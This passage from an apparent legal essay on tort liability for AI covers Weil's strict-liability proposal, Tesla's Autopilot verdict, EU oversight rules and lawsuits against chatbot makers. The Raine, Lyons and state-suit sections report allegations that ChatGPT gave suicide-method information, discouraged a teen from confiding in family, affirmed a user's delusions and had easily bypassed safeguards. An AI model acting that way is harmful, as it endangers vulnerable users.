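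Weil wants to extend the rule to advanced AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, suggests that courts could treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous, and that state legislatures could impose strict liability for certain kinds of AI harm. Courts would be extending the rule considerably, because they would be applying it to software and because chatbots are in everyday use, even though few companies train the most advanced models.

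In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost, and that strict liability would make them bear it. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. He thinks strict liability would encourage research too, since a negligence rule requires developers only to adopt established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe.

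A company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

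0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive another $20 million. Developers would also have to carry insurance that increased with the dangerous capabilities of their models.

The $2 billion would fully reflect the risk only if every such deployment led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If 1 in 10 did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if near misses are unlikely. He also acknowledges that current law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts resist awards many times larger than the victim's loss (here the ratio would be 200 to 1).

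### Replies to Weil's proposal

Several critics think strict liability would hold back useful technology. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches. Both needed a federal regulator's permission, which AI developers in the United States generally do not, so these examples are weaker than they look. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) answers Kevin Frazier, who argued that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil generally answers this kind of objection by arguing that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise projects with wide public benefits.

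*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) is the most detailed scholarly reply. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because it takes more account of benefits that developers don't capture. A model may help millions of people who pay little or nothing for it, while strict liability would make its developer liable for all the harm it causes. But he would make negligence easier to prove. For instance, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

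Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which society relies on them to do. He concludes that lawsuits alone would be inadequate and partly counterproductive, and calls for regulation before harm occurs. Strict liability should reduce one reason for staying ignorant, because the developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger. But Weil's punitive damages could bring that reason back, because a jury would need an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the developer's own research could be the best evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan's case for outside investigators is therefore persuasive even to someone who accepts strict liability.

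Neither side's rule would give an engineer a list of behaviours to put in B, and strict liability provides even less guidance than negligence. A negligence ruling at least identifies a precaution the defendant should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer pays damages and must decide for itself what, if anything, to change.

Sometimes the cheapest response is to change nothing. In the earlier example of the moulding machine, misuse caused an expected loss of $50 per machine and the safer controls cost $200. If strict liability applied, the manufacturer would save money by leaving the controls off and compensating the injured workers. To make that calculation, it would have to foresee that buyers might cut holes in the gate, and know how many do and how often a hole leads to an injury.

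## Whether an inattentive driver relieves the manufacturer of Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and correct its mistakes. Its safety therefore depended on the driver paying attention. If the driver looked away and the car hit someone, was the driver at fault, the manufacturer, or both?

If designers may assume that people follow instructions, the driver is at fault, because Tesla told drivers to keep watching. On the foreseeability view, Tesla is also responsible if it could predict that drivers would look away and could reasonably have done more to prevent or allow for it. A developer who bases the model of human behavior on observations would measure how often drivers look away and design for that rate. If a system must be safe whatever people do, Tesla could not have sold Autopilot, because it was never safe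 without an attentive driver.

### Why supervisors stop watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to watch the automation and deal with whatever it can't handle. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. People also lose skills they no longer use, so they may be out of practice when they suddenly have to take over.

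More reliable automation can make drivers less attentive, which can cancel the safety gain. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is the rate at which the car makes mistakes that the driver must correct, multiplied by the chance that the driver isn't watching at that moment. Suppose a car makes such a mistake every 100 miles and its driver looks away 2 percent of the time. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 5,000 miles. Engineers improve the car until it makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles. If the driver comes to trust it and looks away 20 percent of the time, one mistake still goes uncorrected every 5,000 miles.

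Those figures are invented, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has observed drivers becoming less attentive in real traffic. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2020, 20 volunteers each drove a car for a month. Half of them drove a Volvo with a driver-assistance system called Pilot Assist. By the end, those using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without it. A second Volvo study, in 2024, found that its 29 drivers were doing something else, such as using a phone or eating, for about 30 percent of the time that Pilot Assist was on.

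Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In 2024, the IIHS tested Tesla's reminders with 14 people who had never used Autopilot. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car sensed only whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly.

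The drivers soon learned to respond to the reminders without paying more attention to the road. After the first week, the number of reminders that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64 percent. But the drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards.

These studies were small and measured attention, not crashes. But the volunteers knew cameras were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual. The studies and the case of Uber's distracted test operator make it hard to argue that a carmaker could not foresee inattention.

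### The Autopilot recall

The US regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion by studying crashes. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part.

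The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes NHTSA's diagnosis of a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority." In other words, Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, but did too little to make sure they were watching the road. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

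In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The update did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024, after noting 20 crashes in updated cars. It was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. Its later investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining reports that cars using it had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. A separate investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility had grown to cover 3.2 million vehicles by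 July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That investigation had also reached the stage that usually precedes a recall.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on the phone with an airline to book a flight. He had Autopilot on, although he was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with no central divider and little lighting. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph.

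The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alert. More than a minute earlier, its screen had shown that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The next alert appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched off.

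Tesla's records showed that McGee repeatedly ignored Autopilot's warnings. A driver who ignored enough of them received a "strikeout," which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the trip. But the driver could turn it back on by stopping, shifting into park and then back into drive, and McGee often did. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. One came on the drive that ended in the crash, and he was one chime away from another.

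### The claims against Tesla

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Their experts were Alan Moore, who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. The experts criticised three parts of Autopilot's design.

Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. Tesla could have prevented this by geofencing, which uses the car's location to disable a feature outside approved areas, as Cadillac's Super Cruise already did. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash.

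Tesla monitored drivers with a sensor that responded to hands on the wheel, and McGee kept a hand there while he looked for his phone. Cummings testified that a camera monitoring his face would have detected his inattention sooner. Moore argued that Tesla should have locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week after three strikeouts.

Moore said the car or McGee could have avoided the crash, or at least reduced the impact, if the car had braked or sounded an alert when it detected the obstacles.

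The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design and warning claims to go to trial. Tesla had argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers, and 47 of 675 drivers in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany thought the car could drive itself.

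McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. His testimony illustrates how a driver can accept the instruction to supervise and still underestimate how much depends on his supervision.

Bloom also regarded the car's on-screen messages as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over but did not mention that failing to do so could kill someone. The manual described the danger, but McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida. However, Cummings said the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen, so Bloom let the jury consider whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

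### How the jury divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the jury also found McGee negligent and assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to him and 33 percent to Tesla.

Under comparative fault, a jury can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible, though Tesla had argued that McGee was the sole cause. An injury can have several legal causes as long as each contributed substantially, and Bloom pointed out that a cause need not be the main one.

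The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's 33 percent share came to $19.47 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total judgment in *Benavides v. Tesla* to $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

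The result would have been very different if McGee had sued. If he had lost $3 million and a jury had divided the blame the same way, some states would let him recover 33 percent, or $990,000. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that in most states he would get nothing, because most of the fault was his. It adds that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so a manufacturer may often pay little or nothing for a design that contributed to a death.

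Even when bystanders are the victims, comparative fault can weaken the incentive to improve a design. Suppose a better driver monitor costs $100 per car and prevents $200 of expected harm to bystanders. Under Learned Hand's comparison, the manufacturer should fit it. But if juries always assign the manufacturer 33 percent of the blame, it saves only $66 in compensation by fitting the monitor, less than the $100 cost. Punitive damages can restore the incentive, as can a regulator that requires the monitor.

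### The arguments on appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when several groups filed briefs supporting the company.

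Tesla's main argument is that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. One of its experts had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, including runs at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked SUV at night. Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time, so this is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked. But it doesn't answer the other two claims well, because a car doesn't need to recognise a parked SUV to refuse to turn on Autopilot on Card Sound Road, or to lock out a driver with 23 strikeouts.

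The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues that the missing features were not standard and would have involved trade-offs. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for no reason and be hit from behind. This is a fair point about braking but not about geofencing. The main drawback of geofencing is that drivers lose the convenience of Autopilot on roads where the manual already told them not to use it.

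The weaknesses of the braking claim could still matter, because Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked support in the evidence.

Causation is the plaintiffs' hardest issue. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also run that stop sign. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than others. Bloom held that the plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, without ruling out every other possibility. The IIHS studies make causation plausible for drivers in general, but they can't show what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

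His strikeouts are better evidence because they concern McGee himself. Cummings testified that the rules Tesla introduced with the 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot by the day of the crash. Tesla had information about this particular user's misuse, just as the manufacturer of the moulding machine knew that its customer would cut a hole in the safety gate.

Tesla also argues that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, as McGee was. But he never pressed the pedal more than 20 percent of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on at that level, though they disagreed about whether it could still brake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which the driver pushed the pedal all the way down before his Tesla hit a house and killed a woman. It would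 be much harder to blame Autopilot's design for that crash.

Tesla and the Chamber both warn that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. Tesla acknowledges that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" but argues that it protects many more people. That is a reasonable defence of automatic emergency braking, which has a good record of preventing crashes. It is a weaker defence of partial automation, because in 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Tesla also concedes by this argument that it could foresee the recklessness, so the only remaining question is what it should have done about it. The Fifth Circuit answered a similar question about speeding drivers in *Lebouef*.

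The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, addresses only these damages. It argues that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less to blame than the driver. It relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. The Eleventh Circuit must apply Florida law, so the plaintiffs need to show that their evidence was stronger than in *Banner*.

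The size of the award is also in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to calculate the cap from Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would make no difference if the court used the full $129 million, because three times that is $387 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than an amount equal to Tesla's share. If the compensation stands, the possible totals are:

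| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

Tesla has changed course in other cases, settling at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading. Tesla agreed to drop the name to avoid a 30-day suspension of sales in the state, and has stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

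### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Six years after the crash, the jury considered how Tesla supervised its drivers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems to be designed for supervision from the start, though like Article 9 it applies only to high-risk systems and not to cars.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight must aim to reduce the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

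The article also requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Read narrowly, this requirement might demand little more than a training slide or an on-screen message. McGee's case shows how little such a message can achieve, since he knew he was supposed to supervise the car.

The requirement that oversight be effective supports a more demanding reading. A provider could test whether supervisors notice mistakes by adding some deliberately. Suppose a program screens 200 job applications a day and wrongly rejects 4 of them. If the recruiter checking its work catches only 1 in 4 planted errors, about 3 good candidates a day will probably still be rejected. The provider could then have recruiters assess a sample of applications before seeing the program's answer, or limit how many they review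 in an hour, and then repeat the test.

Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test or set a minimum catch rate, but without the test, a provider has little basis for claiming that its human overseer makes the system safer. The test should also run for weeks, because the drivers in the IIHS studies became less attentive as they got used to the automation.

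## Whether breaking the terms of use relieves a chatbot's developer

Tesla told its drivers to watch the road, and a jury still held it partly responsible when one of them didn't. A chatbot's developer can go further and put its instructions in a contract. People who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using it for self-harm. If someone breaks such a term and dies, can the developer argue that it never had to plan for that behaviour? In the notation of the guaranteed safe AI framework, the question is whether a contract can remove a behaviour from the set B.

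If a user's breach of the terms of use could relieve a chatbot's developer of its duties, the developer could easily limit those duties by adding a clause for every behaviour it would rather not design for.

### What a contract can settle

California's highest court faced a related question in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck his head. The manufacturer argued that he had reported the problem too late under warranty law. The court held that the timing did not matter, because the law does not allow a manufacturer "to define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products."

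Terms of use bind only the people who agreed to them, so they can't determine the rights of a stranger whom a user attacks. In California, a minor who agreed to them can usually cancel the contract, and if the minor has died, the heirs can too.

A ban can serve as a weak warning, because few people read the terms and a ban doesn't explain the danger. It can also count against the company, because a developer that forbids conversations about self-harm has evidently thought of them. Similarly, Snapchat's notice about driving suggested that the company knew people were using the app while driving.

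The terms of use do give a developer the right to close an account, and a breach may persuade a jury to assign part of the blame to an adult user. Under comparative fault, that would reduce the damages, but it would not make the behaviour any less foreseeable.

### *Garcia* and when an app is a product

The rule in *Greenman* applies to products, and chatbot developers dispute that they sell one. A federal court in Florida made the first important ruling on this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her son Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users can treat the characters as companions.

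Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume Garcia's account of the facts was true. Her central holding, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, was that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

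The distinction comes from an older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

Conway's test works well for a missing age check, which is plainly part of the app, but it is harder to apply to flattery. A developer may make a design decision to train a model to agree with its users, but users encounter the result only in the model's words. If those words count as expression, the test could exclude some of the design choices that most affect how a vulnerable person behaves.

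No higher court will review the ruling in that case. Conway refused to send the question to an appeals court early, and the parties then settled. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

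### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The case against Character.AI ended without a decision on whether users' misconduct excused the company. OpenAI has raised that defence in a suit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16.

In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods over several months, offered to draft a note, and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations.

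The Raines blame Adam's death on features of GPT-4o, the model he used, which remembered personal details, imitated human empathy, affirmed what users told it and encouraged them to keep talking. They call his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" and accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety testing to release the model sooner. They are suing for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and are seeking damages and court-ordered safeguards.

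Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, which draws on reports by NBC News and Bloomberg, describes OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company says that, to the extent the death can be attributed to any cause, it resulted from "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use." It argues that Adam broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also says that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

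The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

### How strong the misuse defence is

The kinds of use on OpenAI's list differ greatly in legal weight. "Unauthorized" use is a breach of contract, and most American courts abandoned "unintended" use as a test after *Larsen*. "Unforeseeable" use matters most. Under California's standard jury instruction, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

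That will be hard to prove about a teenager who confides in a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then reported about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI published the figure after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish what the company knew beforehand. But behaviour on that scale is hardly extraordinary, and the rule against it suggests that OpenAI expected some of it. The test in *Moran v. Faberge*, which required only that the maker could foresee the general kind of danger, would lead to the same conclusion.

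OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show what would have happened without ChatGPT. A jury might also view the conversations differently after reading all of them than after reading only the extracts in the complaint.

The referrals can support either side. Directing a person to a crisis line is a sensible precaution, and ending the conversation instead could leave them with nobody to talk to. But if the chatbot made more than 100 referrals, it must have detected signs of danger many times. As with the Tesla driver's 23 strikeouts, the company had information about this particular user, and a precaution that had failed repeatedly was unlikely to work the next time.

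A count of good replies also gives little idea of how safe a long conversation is. Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others. Over 1,000 replies, the chance that at least one is unsafe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, so the risk may rise as a conversation continues. A developer therefore has to test whole conversations over weeks, with users who ignore advice and come back. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so they might accept the first referral and make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

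### The California cases since *Raine*

*Raine* is now one of many similar suits. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together, according to the National Law Review. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would remove the strict liability claims.

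The families could still sue for negligence, which does not require that ChatGPT count as a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that the state should extend product liability to social media features.

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, distinguished between two kinds of danger that a chatbot may pose. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because related cases were already under way in state court.

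In April 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The distinction is also useful for a model of human behavior, because knowing that users often discuss suicide doesn't help much in estimating how often they plan to hurt someone else.

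### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the suits as coordinated, with long passages in common. Florida had brought the first such suit in June. California sued in November over the safeguards OpenAI used in developing its models.

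The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public by calling ChatGPT safe. They allege that it has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. They also object to OpenAI's 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app and to its collection of children's data. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

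OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those of many rivals. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls, that August.

The terms of use are a poor defence to the states' deception claims. In a product liability case, OpenAI can argue that a user's breach contributed to the harm, but a deception claim depends on what the company led people to believe. If OpenAI told parents that an app suited children of 13, a clause elsewhere banning dangerous conversations would not make that statement accurate. The states must still prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and several of their examples may be rare failures of a product that is safe for most people.

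### Deliberate crime and the fertiliser bombs

Someone who uses a product to commit murder differs from a teenager in distress or a worker in a hurry. Courts have been reluctant to hold manufacturers responsible for such crimes, even when the product made the crime far more destructive. The clearest decisions came from lawsuits over two terrorist attacks in the 1990s.

In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Victims sued the company they believed had made the chemical, alleging that it had sold an explosive grade labelled as fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims. The court treated the bombing as a supervening cause, meaning a later act so independent and unexpected that it breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

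The victims pointed out that terrorists had used such bombs before. The judges answered that making one was so difficult that the few people who could do it were not a "recognizable percentage" of the population. They also found that the fertiliser was no more dangerous than its ordinary buyers would expect, and that the company had no duty to warn its suppliers about criminals.

The other case arose from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, argued that manufacturers could have added something to their fertiliser to make it harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit rejected the claim. The fertiliser was safe as sold and became a bomb only after the terrorists combined it with other materials, so the judges concluded that it had no design defect and that the terrorists had caused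 the harm.

Both courts gave more weight to how unlikely such an attack was than to how many people it could kill. Learned Hand's comparison multiplies the two, so a precaution can be worth its cost even if only one buyer in many millions is a terrorist. Both decisions may still have been right, because an additive would have raised the price of every bag and might not have stopped a determined bomber. In 2007, Congress chose a different precaution and required buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate to register with the government.

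### The Florida State University shooting

A suit in a Florida federal court will test whether the same reasoning protects a chatbot's developer. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into the company.

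OpenAI's position resembles that of the fertiliser makers in one important way, because the gunman himself chose to kill and carried out the shooting. If he asked only questions that thousands of harmless people ask, the analogy is close, and the court should probably dismiss the case.

The analogy is weaker on the other points:

| | Fertiliser | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed for the misuse | Considerable | Little beyond typing |
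| Changes made to the product | Turned into a bomb | None |
| What the maker can observe | Nothing after the sale | Every message |
| What the maker can do at the time | Nothing | Refuse, refer the user to help, or close the account |

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known therefore depends partly on what the gunman's messages said. Chatbot users may state their intentions outright, whereas a fertiliser maker never hears what its customers intend. If the gunman stated his, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was hidden. Even then, it could be hard to prove that a person at the company knew, because software handles most conversations without anyone reading them.

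The duty to warn is a separate problem. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's highest court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim of a patient they know to be dangerous. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, and it has far more users than a therapist has patients.

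Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and a program flags 90 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 real planners and about 800,000 innocent people, so only about 1 alert in 890 would be genuine. Sending every alert to the police would overwhelm them and expose many people to suspicion because of a novel they were writing or a bad joke.

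OpenAI's objection to a general duty to warn is therefore persuasive. But the same program could make the chatbot decline to discuss tactics, which would barely inconvenience an innocent user, and staff could review the small share of conversations that looked most serious. So a developer may have a duty not to help a user even if it has no duty to report him. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Liriano*, when it allowed a failure-to-warn claim although the manufacturer had no duty to design against the removal of a guard.

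### Products that remain under the maker's control

OpenAI can take these cheaper precautions because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. Most of product liability law developed around objects that leave the maker's hands. California's jury instruction describes misuse as happening after the product has left the manufacturer's possession, but in an ordinary sense ChatGPT never leaves OpenAI's possession.

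A chatbot also takes part in the misuse by replying to the user. The manufacturer of the moulding machine was not present when the customer cut a hole in the gate, and the machine could not respond. A chatbot's reply can depend on the user's message, so its developer can design a different response to each kind of misuse. The developer may be unable to reduce d, the share of people who seek dangerous help, but it directly influences h, the chance that the attempt leads to harm.

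A developer can still control how its chatbot is used after the first signs of trouble. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court for protection from her former boyfriend, who she said had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May. A court could not have ordered Hobart to switch off one of its meat grinders remotely. The order shows that a developer can act against a single user, though a banned person may open another account or use a rival's chatbot.

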